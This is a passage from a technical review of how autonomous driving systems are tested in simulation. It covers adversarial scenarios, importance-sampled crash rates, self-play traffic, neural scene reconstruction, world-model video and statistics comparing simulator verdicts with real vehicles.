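Here $h$ is negative while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and positive otherwise. The maximum is the value of $h$ at the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum runs over every way $\pi$ of driving the tested car. If $V^*$ is negative, at least one way of driving avoids the collision. The search strongly penalises any movement that makes the estimate positive.

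The team ran 1,000 Waymo scenes twice. In one run, the tested car repeated its recorded path, so it could not react. In the other, Diffusion Planner drove the car.

| Method | Collisions when the car cannot react | Scenes that Diffusion Planner solves |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
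| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The avoidability check lowered the collision rate by less than 7 percentage points and raised the share of solvable scenes by 34 points. The test only shows that Diffusion Planner failed to avoid most of Adv-BMT's collisions, although Cui and colleagues call them theoretically unavoidable. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, this planner often collided even when it was given the true object positions. It also drove the car in a third of the runs used to train the avoidability network, which may favour SaFeR. At most 13.5% of SaFeR's scenes would help engineers find faults in Diffusion Planner itself, and the collisions in some of those scenes may be unavoidable.

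The limit of 20 movements also affects the collision rate, which drops to 20.3% with a limit of 10 and rises only to 79.4% with a limit of 50. The higher limit also makes the attacking vehicles' speeds much less like those in the recordings.

Other teams screen for avoidability in simpler ways. AdvSim keeps the human driver's original path free of collisions, and *CriticalScenes* (2026) pairs each threat with a verified avoidance path. Both methods prove that an escape exists, but not that the car could have known in time that it needed one. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

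$$d_{stop}=\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5$$

At 50 km/h, this is 16.3 metres. The rule is lenient because a single such instant is enough for a crash to count as avoidable. If a pedestrian jumps out 5 metres in front of a car on an empty road, the crash counts as avoidable because the road was clear a moment earlier. *Teach-to-Crash* therefore treats the result as weak evidence.

### From failures to a crash rate

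Engineers who find a plausible and avoidable failure still don't know how often it would happen. They can estimate this with importance sampling, which Innes and Ramamoorthy applied to missed detections and which also works for the behaviour of other drivers. The simulator draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and weights each crash by its real probability $p$ divided by its sampling probability $q$. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

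Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 on real roads is dangerous, and the simulator makes half of its cut-ins dangerous. Each dangerous case then has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 1,000 runs, the car crashes in 50 of the 500 dangerous cut-ins and in none of the ordinary ones. The estimated crash rate is $50\times0.0002/1{,}000$, or 10 crashes per million cut-ins. Without importance sampling, it would take about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

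The real frequency of dangerous cut-ins enters the calculation as a plain multiplier, so any error in it carries straight into the answer:

| Assumed share of dangerous cut-ins | Weight of each crash | Estimated crashes per million cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.00004 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 | 50 |

The simulated crashes are the same in every row. If the true share is 1 in 2,000 and the researchers assume 1 in 10,000, their estimate is one-fifth of the correct value. Running more simulations would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

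The low estimate also depends on ordinary cut-ins being almost perfectly safe, which this experiment can't establish. None of the 500 ordinary runs crashed, but that is compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 per million. Each of these runs has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would have raised the estimate from 10 to about 2,010 per million.

A well-chosen $q$ can greatly reduce the number of simulated miles needed. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues estimated that 1,000 simulated miles exposed a car to as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million real ones. A poor choice can waste the simulations. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), drawing the leading car's acceleration from a uniform distribution left the crash rate essentially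 unknown after a million simulations, because the random accelerations largely cancelled out and made the car easy to follow.

Whole drives are harder than single cut-ins because the weight is multiplied by a factor for every altered decision, so it can become extremely large or small. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore alter the traffic at only a few moments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that changes one critical vehicle and mixes natural behaviour into its dangerous behaviour. If natural behaviour makes up a tenth of the mixture, no single decision can multiply the weight by more than ten.

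These methods don't show how often dangerous scenarios occur in real traffic. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), even realistic simulated traffic may produce dangerous events at the wrong rate, because the recordings behind it contain so few. The paper's method gives each simulated driver a chance of making certain human errors and scales these chances until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. It assumes that doubling the chance of an error doubles the number of crashes that error causes. This assumption may fail when errors combine, as when a speeding driver is also looking at a phone. Because the traffic is tuned to crash statistics, a match with those same statistics isn't independent evidence that the traffic is realistic.

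### Traffic that teaches itself

Self-play trains every simulated road user by reinforcement learning among copies of itself, so dangerous encounters arise without recordings or scripts. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

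Simplified observations make this speed possible. Each agent receives points along the lanes and road edges, stop lines and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes, headings and speeds of nearby road users. These inputs include some noise but no sensor data. A single network with six million parameters controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The training randomly varies each agent's penalties for crashing or running a red light, which produces both cautious and reckless drivers. Agents don't know each other's penalties, so they have to cope with the full range of drivers.

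The same policy, without further training, beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, though Xiaomi's planner has since scored 94.5. In 44,097 Waymax scenarios, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged five to be the policy's fault. They blamed most of the others on IDM vehicles, some of which swerved into the car, and on scenarios that began with a collision already in progress. The reviewers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the incidents.

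In a separate test, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a rate of about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for US drivers. But they set every vehicle in this test to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances. The policy was driving among careful copies of itself, so the figure has the same weakness as the cut-in in front of the IDM van.

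Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show that self-taught driving habits can differ from human ones. They trained similar but much smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. In 63 tests, a car on a main road met another at a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one test. In real traffic, a car with these habits could pull out in front of a human driver who has priority and doesn't expect to stop.

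Some agents also learned to run red lights by using the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line, because the simulator penalised them only for crossing the line. On CARLA's Longest6 routes, the better of the two networks scored 23, compared with Gigaflow's 92. Sisask and colleagues say the collision and off-road rates are still too high for real use, and training will have to include hidden objects and detection errors.

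Gigaflow's developers worked entirely in simulation and write that they will need further techniques to transfer the policy before they can make claims about the physical world. The closest published road test uses a different policy. In *DriveZero*, a Xiaomi team inspired by Gigaflow trained a planner with self-play on scenes from its own driving logs, mixing in recorded perception output. The team then ran the planner on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road, but *DriveZero* gives no distance, number of human interventions or crash rate for these drives. The lorry-software company PlusAI also trains its driving system with self-play, as described in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It adds a separate safety layer that checks every planned path for collisions, but publishes no road-test results for the method.

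## Rebuilding sensor data from recorded drives

Gigaflow does not need to render images, but an end-to-end network drives from camera images. In *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lindström (2026) points out that engineers can test such a network only with realistic sensor data.

### Why game-engine images differ from camera images

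A game engine starts with 3D models made by artists and calculates how light falls on them. It may repeat one texture along a whole street, while real asphalt has patches, oil stains and worn paint. It also only approximates how light bounces between wet roads, windows and car bodies.

The engine also has to imitate the camera. A real lens distorts straight lines and scatters bright light, the sensor chip adds noise, and software adjusts exposure and colour. Lindström writes that a realistic imitation takes a lot of engineering and detailed knowledge of specifications that manufacturers don't publish.

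Many car cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If this takes 30 milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s moves 0.9 metres between the top and bottom rows, so upright posts appear to lean. Two cameras on the same car can also show the same object in different colours because their exposure settings differ.

A neural network can come to depend on any of these details, as the end-to-end system on the model-car track apparently did.

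### From a recording to an editable scene

Neural reconstruction builds the scene from a recorded drive instead of hand-made models. A car with cameras, lidar and accurate positioning drives down a street once. Software then separates the moving objects from the background, because a van that appears in a different place in every image would otherwise smear along the road.

NeuRAD and SplatAD, two reconstruction systems that Lindström helped develop, need people to mark each moving object with a 3D box throughout the recording. A later system, IDSplat, finds and tracks the objects with general-purpose vision networks and performs about as well as SplatAD. Each object gets its own coordinate system, so it stays in one piece when its box moves.

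The next step is to fit a model of the scene to the recorded images. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF), which NeuRAD uses, is a neural network trained on a single scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. *Gaussian splatting*, which SplatAD uses, stores the scene as a large number of soft-edged ellipsoids called splats, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. Both methods calculate the colour $C$ of a pixel by blending everything along its line of sight, from front to back:

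$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th point or splat and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity. The product is the share of light from that point or splat that gets past everything in front of it. A NeRF calculates opacity from the density $\sigma_i$ and the distance $\delta_i$ between neighbouring points, as $\alpha_i=1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}$. The software compares the calculated pixels with the recorded ones, adjusts the model to reduce the difference, and repeats until they match closely.

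The software can show what the car would have seen half a metre further left by moving the virtual camera and calculating the same sum. It can make the van brake earlier by moving the van's box. It can also calculate lidar distances from the same model, and NeuRAD additionally reproduces the width of the laser beam and pulses that don't return. SplatAD runs in real time and is about ten times as fast as NeuRAD at both fitting and rendering the scene.

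### Where a rebuilt scene breaks down

The fitting process checks the model only from places where the recording car has been. Suppose the model puts a wall 25 metres ahead when it is really 20 metres away. From the recorded position, the wall can still cover the right pixels. If the tested car moves two metres to the side, the wall should shift by 114 pixels in an image 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree view, but in the model it shifts by only 91. Lidar helps to prevent such errors on surfaces it can measure. Other errors remain as blur, ghost images or floating fragments.

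Some surfaces are missing from the recording. If the car passed a parked van on one side, its cameras never saw the other side, so the software has to leave a hole there or invent the surface. This limits the tests engineers can run, because turning the van around or driving the tested car past the van's far side would expose the missing surface.

Reflections and shadows depend on where objects are, so they can be wrong after engineers edit a recording. A puddle may still reflect a red car that they have removed. Lindström writes that the shortcuts that make Gaussian splatting fast also make reflections, refraction and shadows harder to model. Tracing individual rays through a mesh could handle these effects better, and part of the thesis is about building such meshes faster.

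Vehicle lights can be wrong too. If a car never braked in the recording, its brake lights stay dark when engineers make it brake in the simulation, and the tested system loses a cue that human drivers rely on. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) therefore adds light signals to its simulated vehicles.

Pedestrians are difficult to reconstruct because they change shape as they walk. NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, so it cannot properly reproduce swinging arms and legs. This is a serious weakness in a safety test, since pedestrians were already harder to detect than vehicles in real camera images.

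### How detectors react to rendered images

Measures of image quality compare a rendered image $\hat x$ with the real image $x$ of the same moment. For a driving test, the driving system $f$ should react to both in the same way, so that $f(\hat x)\approx f(x)$. A blurred tree can lower the measured quality without affecting the driving, while a small smudge in place of a traffic light can barely lower it and still change how the system drives.

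*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this difference for neural reconstruction. The researchers rebuilt 111 nuScenes scenes with NeuRAD, held back some of the recorded images, and rendered the same views. They then ran three camera-based detectors on the real and rendered images. Average precision and detection agreement are on a scale from 0 to 100. As in Waabi's lidar study, agreement measures how closely the two sets of detections match.

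| Detector | Precision, real images | Precision, rendered images | Agreement | After fine-tuning: real | After fine-tuning: rendered | After fine-tuning: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 57.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 80.7 |

The detectors PETR and BEVFormer performed equally well on real images, but BEVFormer performed far better than PETR on rendered ones. An engineer who compared them only in simulation would have wrongly concluded that BEVFormer was the better detector. Both detectors saw the same rendered images, so a simulator's realism depends on the system under test as well as on the images.

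The last three columns show the results after the detectors were fine-tuned to tolerate rendering faults. The team trained another network to make real photographs look like NeuRAD's renderings and mixed its output into the detectors' training images. This narrowed the gap between real and rendered images for all three detectors. PETR's score on real images fell by 7 points, but it fell by only 3.5 with a different recipe that used actual renderings. Fine-tuning also changes the software under test, so the results apply to a real car only if it runs the fine-tuned version.

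The team then moved the virtual cameras sideways. BEVFormer's agreement with its detections in the real, unshifted images fell from 77.4 with no shift to 68.3 at one metre and 59.5 at two. A lane change moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways, further than the study tested. Some of this decline would probably occur with a real camera too, because its view changes when it moves two metres to the side.

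MapTRv2, a network that finds lane lines and road edges, scored 24.6 on images rendered from the usual camera angles and 5.2 on images rendered with the cameras turned 90 degrees. Training it on rotated renderings raised the second score to 17.3, so much of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with such views rather than poor rendering.

Lindström and colleagues also found that, of the image measures they tested, LPIPS and FID best predicted BEVFormer's agreement. Both compare features that a neural network extracts from the images, rather than pixels. FID doesn't need a matching photograph, so engineers can use it on shifted views to estimate how far a car can move from the recorded path before the images become unreliable.

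These figures come from favourable conditions, since the team left out night scenes and heavy rain. No neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. The 2026 thesis includes this study as its paper on the gap between real and rendered data. SplatAD and IDSplat have since made reconstruction faster and reduced labelling costs, but those gains are not evidence that a detector reacts correctly to the reconstructed data.

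### Video generated while the car drives

A *world model* generates new video in response to the car's actions instead of rendering a stored scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), published in June, describes one that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving video from 15 countries. The model works with AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which tracks where everything is.

At each step, the driving policy chooses a path and AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users. AlpaSim then draws a simple sketch for each camera, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles. OmniDreams turns the sketches into realistic video, guided by its own earlier frames and a text description of the weather and lighting. Only the first frame has to come from outside the model. By changing the text, engineers can simulate the same street in snow or at night, which they can't do with a reconstruction of a sunny drive.

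The four-camera version generates video in blocks of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds. The movements of the car and other road users are fixed for each block, since a change partway through would make the video wrong. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7.4 metres during one block. If a pedestrian steps out just after a block has started, the policy can't react until the next one, so a simulated collision may be a false alarm caused by the simulator's delay.

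NVIDIA tested whether the OmniDreams simulator leads to the same conclusions as NuRec, its reconstruction system based on Gaussian splatting. Four driving policies drove through 501 scenes in both simulators, for 20 seconds per scene. One policy was built from OmniDreams, and the other three were versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators when collisions and road departures were counted together, with the OmniDreams policy first and the one-camera version last.

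OmniDreams was compared with another simulator, NuRec, and no real car drove the scenes, so NVIDIA goes too far in calling the result direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. NVIDIA argues that NuRec closely matches the original recording as long as the car stays near the recorded path. This is reasonable for the images, but it doesn't show that a policy would crash as often on the road as in simulation. The ranking was also fairly easy to get right, because three of the four policies were the same network with different numbers of cameras, and any usable simulator should rank the versions with more cameras higher.

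The test counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's images deteriorate quickly, while OmniDreams's stay much more stable. This stability is the main reason for using a world model. The agreement between the two simulators therefore provides little evidence about the situations in which OmniDreams is supposed to be better.

NVIDIA measured that stability with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of videos. A low value means that the generated videos resemble real driving footage, but they may still show the wrong street. When the car's cameras see behind a parked van, a reconstruction may show a blurred hole, and a world model may show a neat but invented hedge. The hedge looks better, and the driving system may react to it more normally, but both images would omit a child who was really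 standing there.

The images also get worse as the model builds on its own output. In 20-second runs, the FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. NVIDIA had limited this rise by training with longer videos. Without them, the FVD in the last five seconds was 409.2. A driving system that does worse towards the end of a run may therefore be reacting to worse images.

Another problem is that the video can contain objects that AlpaSim doesn't track. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams that can animate an unusual object, such as an animal, after an engineer edits it into the first frame, even if the object has no box in AlpaSim's sketch. This helps test how a system reacts to rare sights, but if the simulator checks for collisions using its own list of objects, the car can drive through the animal and still pass the test.

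The two approaches can be combined. NVIDIA also trained OmniDreams to remove blur and ghosting from NuRec's images while keeping the layout of the recorded street. However, generating video takes much more computing power than rendering a reconstruction. OmniDreams needs one NVIDIA GB300 processor to generate video for one camera in real time, and NVIDIA used 16 for its fastest four-camera set-up.

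Other vehicles also have to react realistically. *Making the World React Realistically* (November 2026) presents a world model with its own traffic policy and tests it in 288 difficult six-second scenarios. It judges the traffic by comparing braking, closing speeds and times to collision for 1,715 vehicles with the recorded values. This can expose absurd behaviour, but a perfect match isn't necessarily the goal, because if the tested car cuts in where the human driver didn't, the vehicles behind it should brake harder than they did in the recording.

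### Pseudo-simulation

Rendering every frame in response to the car's movements takes a lot of compute. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) proposes a method that needs less because it prepares the images in advance. NAVSIM v2 uses this method.

The driving system first plans a path from a recorded image, as in an open-loop test. For the moment when that path ends, the researchers have already rendered a set of views with Gaussian splatting, each with the car in a slightly different position, at a different angle or at a different speed. The system plans again from these views. Its score in each one counts more the closer the view is to where its own first plan would have taken the car. In simplified form, the weight of view $i$ is

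$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the end of the plan to the position of the view, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight declines. With $\sigma=0.5$ metres and two views, one 0.2 metres away and one a full metre away, the nearer view gets 87% of the weight. If the system scores 0.9 there and 0.2 in the other, the weighted score is 0.81.

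This method tests whether a system can recover from a small mistake, which an ordinary open-loop test can't do. All systems use the same prepared images, so no renderer has to run during the test. But errors can build up over only one extra step. If a plan ends far from every prepared view, the score also depends on images that the car would never have seen.

Cao and colleagues report that scores from pseudo-simulation predicted scores from closed-loop simulation with an $R^2$ of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the best existing open-loop method. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between systems that the prediction accounts for. The typical error is therefore $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the spread between systems, compared with about 55% for the open-loop method. This is accurate enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but not to rank two similar ones. The comparison is again with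 a simulator, so a fault that both tests share, such as unrealistic traffic, would not lower the correlation.

### Closed-loop tests in photorealistic scenes

Several benchmarks now let end-to-end systems drive through reconstructed streets. According to *Argus* (2026), AlpaSim's main track has 441 public validation scenes of about 20 seconds, and Odyssey has 100 scenes with either replayed or reactive traffic. HUGSIM's official score is based on the plan the system proposes at each step, while some researchers use a version based on the path the car actually drives.

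High open-loop scores often don't carry over to these tests, a problem *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines. For example, *Lao Siji* (2026) lists AutoVLA, a driving system based on a vision-language model, with 89.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM v1 but only 0.185 out of 1 in AlpaSim, where it scored zero in 299 scenes.

We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop comes from AutoVLA's own driving. Small driving errors may have built up, as they do in any closed loop, or the rendered images may have made its plans worse. Engineers could narrow this down by giving the system the recorded and rendered images of the same moment and comparing the two plans. If the plans differ even on the recorded path, some of the simulated failures might not have happened with real images.

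NavSafe-∞, which Bao, Ruan and colleagues released in September 2026, focuses on dangerous situations. Its 280 scenarios fall into 28 categories and are based on events in real driving logs. *AutoAgent0* (2026) gives results for eight driving systems, averaged over three runs. For three of the systems, it also gives results with AutoAgent0, a safety layer that checks each planned path against separate detections and uses a language model to choose an alternative when it rejects the plan.

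| Driving system | Driving score | Success rate | Success rate with AutoAgent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 64.7 | 50.7% | – |
| GTRS-Dense | 64.3 | 49.5% | – |
| SparseDriveV2 | 65.3 | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| MTDrive-SFT | 48.8 | 31.8% | – |
| AutoVLA | 51.1 | 29.5% | – |
| LTF | 53.0 | 27.7% | 60.5% |
| RAP | 47.7 | 27.3% | – |
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8 | 21.0% | 52.3% |

Even the best unaided system failed in about half of these dangerous scenarios. The top three systems are too close to rank. DrivoR succeeded in about five more scenarios than SparseDriveV2, but SparseDriveV2 has the higher driving score. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports an even smaller gain on the same benchmark, from 29.40% to 31.07%, for a method that judges a planner's paths.

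NavSafe-∞'s 28 categories contain only ten scenarios each on average. A system that passed all ten in a category could still fail up to 26% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. NavSafe-∞ is therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to showing that a system has mastered a category such as traffic incidents.

AutoAgent0's language model can take seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. Its large gains can therefore carry over to a real road only if the simulated traffic kept moving while the model was computing its choice. The safety layer also made the ride less comfortable.

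Photorealistic images don't guarantee that a test depends on what the cameras see. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a version of DrivoR that uses memory in place of camera images. On HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, with runs of up to 56 seconds, this version scored 32.2% and the camera version scored 36.4%. The paper concludes that a system without cameras can compete when it interacts little with moving traffic. In RealEngine, another photorealistic simulator, the camera version's lead grew substantially in closed loop, but that comparison covered only 14 scenes.

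If a car can nearly pass a test without cameras, the test is weak evidence of how the car would react to a real street, however good the images are. Researchers can check for this by rerunning each scenario with the camera images blanked out. The scenarios whose results change are the ones that test vision, and scoring them separately would be more informative than averaging over the whole set.

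## Checking simulator verdicts against real vehicles

NVIDIA checked OmniDreams against another simulator, and Cao and colleagues checked pseudo-simulation the same way. To find errors that two simulators share, researchers need a physical car as the reference, and they must choose whether to compare the sensor data, the car's path, its scores or the pass-or-fail verdicts.

### Comparing sensor data, paths and scores

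Sensor data is the easiest to compare because it requires only recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists image measures such as structural similarity and FID. These don't measure how the driving software responds to the data. In Waabi's paired lidar tests, for example, adding stray points brought the detections closer to the real ones but left the plans as different as before.

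To compare paths, researchers can take the commands that a real car received, give them to the simulated car, and measure how far it strays. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the *offline replay error*:

$$\mathcal E=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{sim}-s_t^{real}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the car's state at step $t$, such as its position, and $T$ is the number of steps. The error depends heavily on the length of the recording. If the simulated car accelerates by 0.1 m/s² too much, it is 1.25 metres ahead after 5 seconds and 5 metres ahead after 10. The average squared error is 16 times larger for the longer recording, although the acceleration error is the same in both.

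Replay also prevents the controller from correcting the car's path, so it can make a simulator look worse than it is in closed loop. The simulated model car turned far too tightly, yet its runs had the same outcomes as the real ones once the planner had the true obstacle positions. But even a small path error can change the outcome. An error of 10 centimetres is harmless on an empty road but can cause a collision if the car is passing a parked van with 5 centimetres to spare.

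Comparing scores requires several driving systems, each tested both in simulation and on a real vehicle. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated scores $x_i$ and the real scores $y_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A correlation near 1 means that the systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality, even if their scores differ. If three planners succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated drives but in 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, although the simulator overstates every success rate by 30 percentage points. Engineers can use this simulator to rank the planners, but not to predict how often any of them will succeed on the road.

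One very weak system can also inflate the correlation between simulation and road scores. Suppose four planners score 80, 82, 84 and 86 in simulation and 62, 60, 61 and 59 on the road. The correlation is −0.8, and the planner that scores highest in simulation scores lowest on the road. Adding a planner that barely works, scoring 20 in simulation and 10 on the road, raises the correlation to 0.99.

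Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between a policy's average performance in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small by accident. If a car fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios in simulation and a different 50 on the road, both failure rates are 5% and the gap is zero, even though the simulator predicted none of the real failures.

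### How 95% agreement can hide most failures

Comparing verdicts one scenario at a time exposes such mismatches. Suppose researchers run 1,000 scenarios both in a simulator and with a real car, with these invented results:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 40 (false confidence) | 980 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 (false alarms) | 10 | 20 |
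| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The verdicts agree in 950 scenarios, or 95%, but the simulator missed 40 of the 50 real failures. A program that returned "pass" for every scenario would also agree with the real car 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, exposes the problem. Two unrelated tests with these pass rates would agree in $0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.05=93.2\%$ of scenarios, so

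$$\kappa=\frac{0.95-0.932}{1-0.932}\approx0.26$$

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 40 cases of false confidence are 4% of the simulated passes and 80% of the real failures. An engineer deciding whether to trust a particular pass needs the 4%, while one who relies on simulation to find faults needs the 80%. A paper that reports only a "false confidence rate" should therefore give the denominator. The problem also arises outside driving. *SimVerity* (2026), which measures how often a simulated pass becomes a failure in deployment, also discusses smart-home and software agents.

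Engineers can reduce false confidence by making the simulated test stricter, for instance by failing any run in which the car comes within a metre of an obstacle. Some of the 40 missed failures would then show up in simulation, but some of the 940 harmless runs would become false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting how often each error occurs, and separating routine scenarios from those near the line between pass and fail.

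Even a perfect simulator wouldn't always agree with a real car, because the car doesn't always repeat its own result. If the car fails a scenario with probability $p$, two real runs produce different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$. The modular system in the model-car experiment failed half its real runs in the harder scenario. At that rate, two real runs would give different verdicts about half the time. In such scenarios, researchers need to repeat the runs and compare failure rates instead of single verdicts.

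### What 235 studies measured

Researchers seldom report the verdicts needed for such a table. For their October 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 4,195 publications in the Scopus database. They removed those without verifiable peer review, screened the rest, and kept 235 studies that measure the reality gap in testing or try to reduce it.

| What the studies compared | Number of studies |
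|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception results | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No metric reported | 23 |

A study can appear in more than one row. Only 61 studies used metrics from more than one of the first four rows, and three used all four. Only eight reported a pass-or-fail or disengagement rate.

About 76% of the studies (179) try to reduce the gap, while the other 56 only measure it. Fifteen of those 179 contain no substantive test of whether their method worked. Over half of all the studies compare simulation with reality directly, but the real-world data is often a recording, which can't show what the car would have encountered on a different path.

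A difference between simulator and reality affects a verdict only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to change the outcome. Suppose a simulator leaves out a processing delay of 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, it underestimates the stopping distance by 1.4 metres. If the real car needs 22 metres to stop, it hits a pedestrian 21 metres ahead, while the simulated car stops in time. For a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the same error doesn't change the outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 235 studies traced a discrepancy to a changed verdict.

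None of the studies addresses localisation, the estimation of the car's own position, as an aspect of the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded each study's specific research target separately, and only seven studies include localisation there. It deserves more attention, because an error in the car's own position shifts everything else relative to its map.

The search covered one database and only English-language publications since 2018, and the peer-review rule excluded company reports and papers available only as preprints. The three reviewers divided most of the screening, so a second person did not check every decision. They measured their agreement, a kappa of 0.79, on just ten pilot studies. The counts describe what researchers published, not how well their methods work, since several papers can come from the same experiment.

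### Simulated scenarios repeated on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared verdicts from simulation with verdicts from tests of a full-size car. They described a scenario and its safety requirements in a formal language so that software could generate test cases and judge the results. They then repeated selected simulated cases on a test track.

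Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the other 37.5% were false alarms. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, and the other 6.7% gave false confidence.

These percentages seem to show that the simulator's passes were more trustworthy than its failures. But how many real failures it would miss depends on how common failures are in the simulated set. The table applies the two percentages to 1,000 scenarios:

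| Scenarios that fail in simulation | Overall agreement | Real failures caught | Real failures missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 313 | 34 | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 63 | 60 | 49% |
| 20 | 93% | 13 | 66 | 84% |

As failures become rarer, overall agreement between the simulator and real vehicles rises, but the simulator misses a larger share of the failures. This is because even a small error rate among 980 simulated passes produces more real failures than there are simulated failures.

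The last row may be too pessimistic, because testers tend to take interesting cases to the track, while an ordinary set contains many easy scenarios, such as an empty road, where a false pass is unlikely. The percentages are also uncertain if they come from few cases, and they could come from as few as 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. With samples that small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of false confidence would run from almost zero to 32%.

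Paired tests are expensive, but a simulator can make them go further even if its verdicts are biased. The mapping study describes a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. Suppose engineers run $n$ scenarios both on the track and in simulation, and a much larger number $N$ in simulation only. They can estimate the real average as

$$\hat\mu=\bar y_n-\beta\,(\bar x_n-\bar x_N)$$

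where $\bar y_n$ is the average real result, $\bar x_n$ the average simulated result for the same scenarios, and $\bar x_N$ the simulated average over the large set. If the track scenarios happened to be harder than usual, the simulated results reveal this and the formula corrects for it. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction.

If engineers choose $\beta$ well and $N$ is very large, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulated and real results of individual scenarios. With a correlation of 0.9, they need only about a fifth as many track runs for the same precision. In the invented table with 95% agreement, the correlation is 0.29, so the simulator would save only about 9% of the runs. The track scenarios also have to be a random sample of the larger set, not a selection of interesting cases.

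### A policy trained in CARLA drives a van

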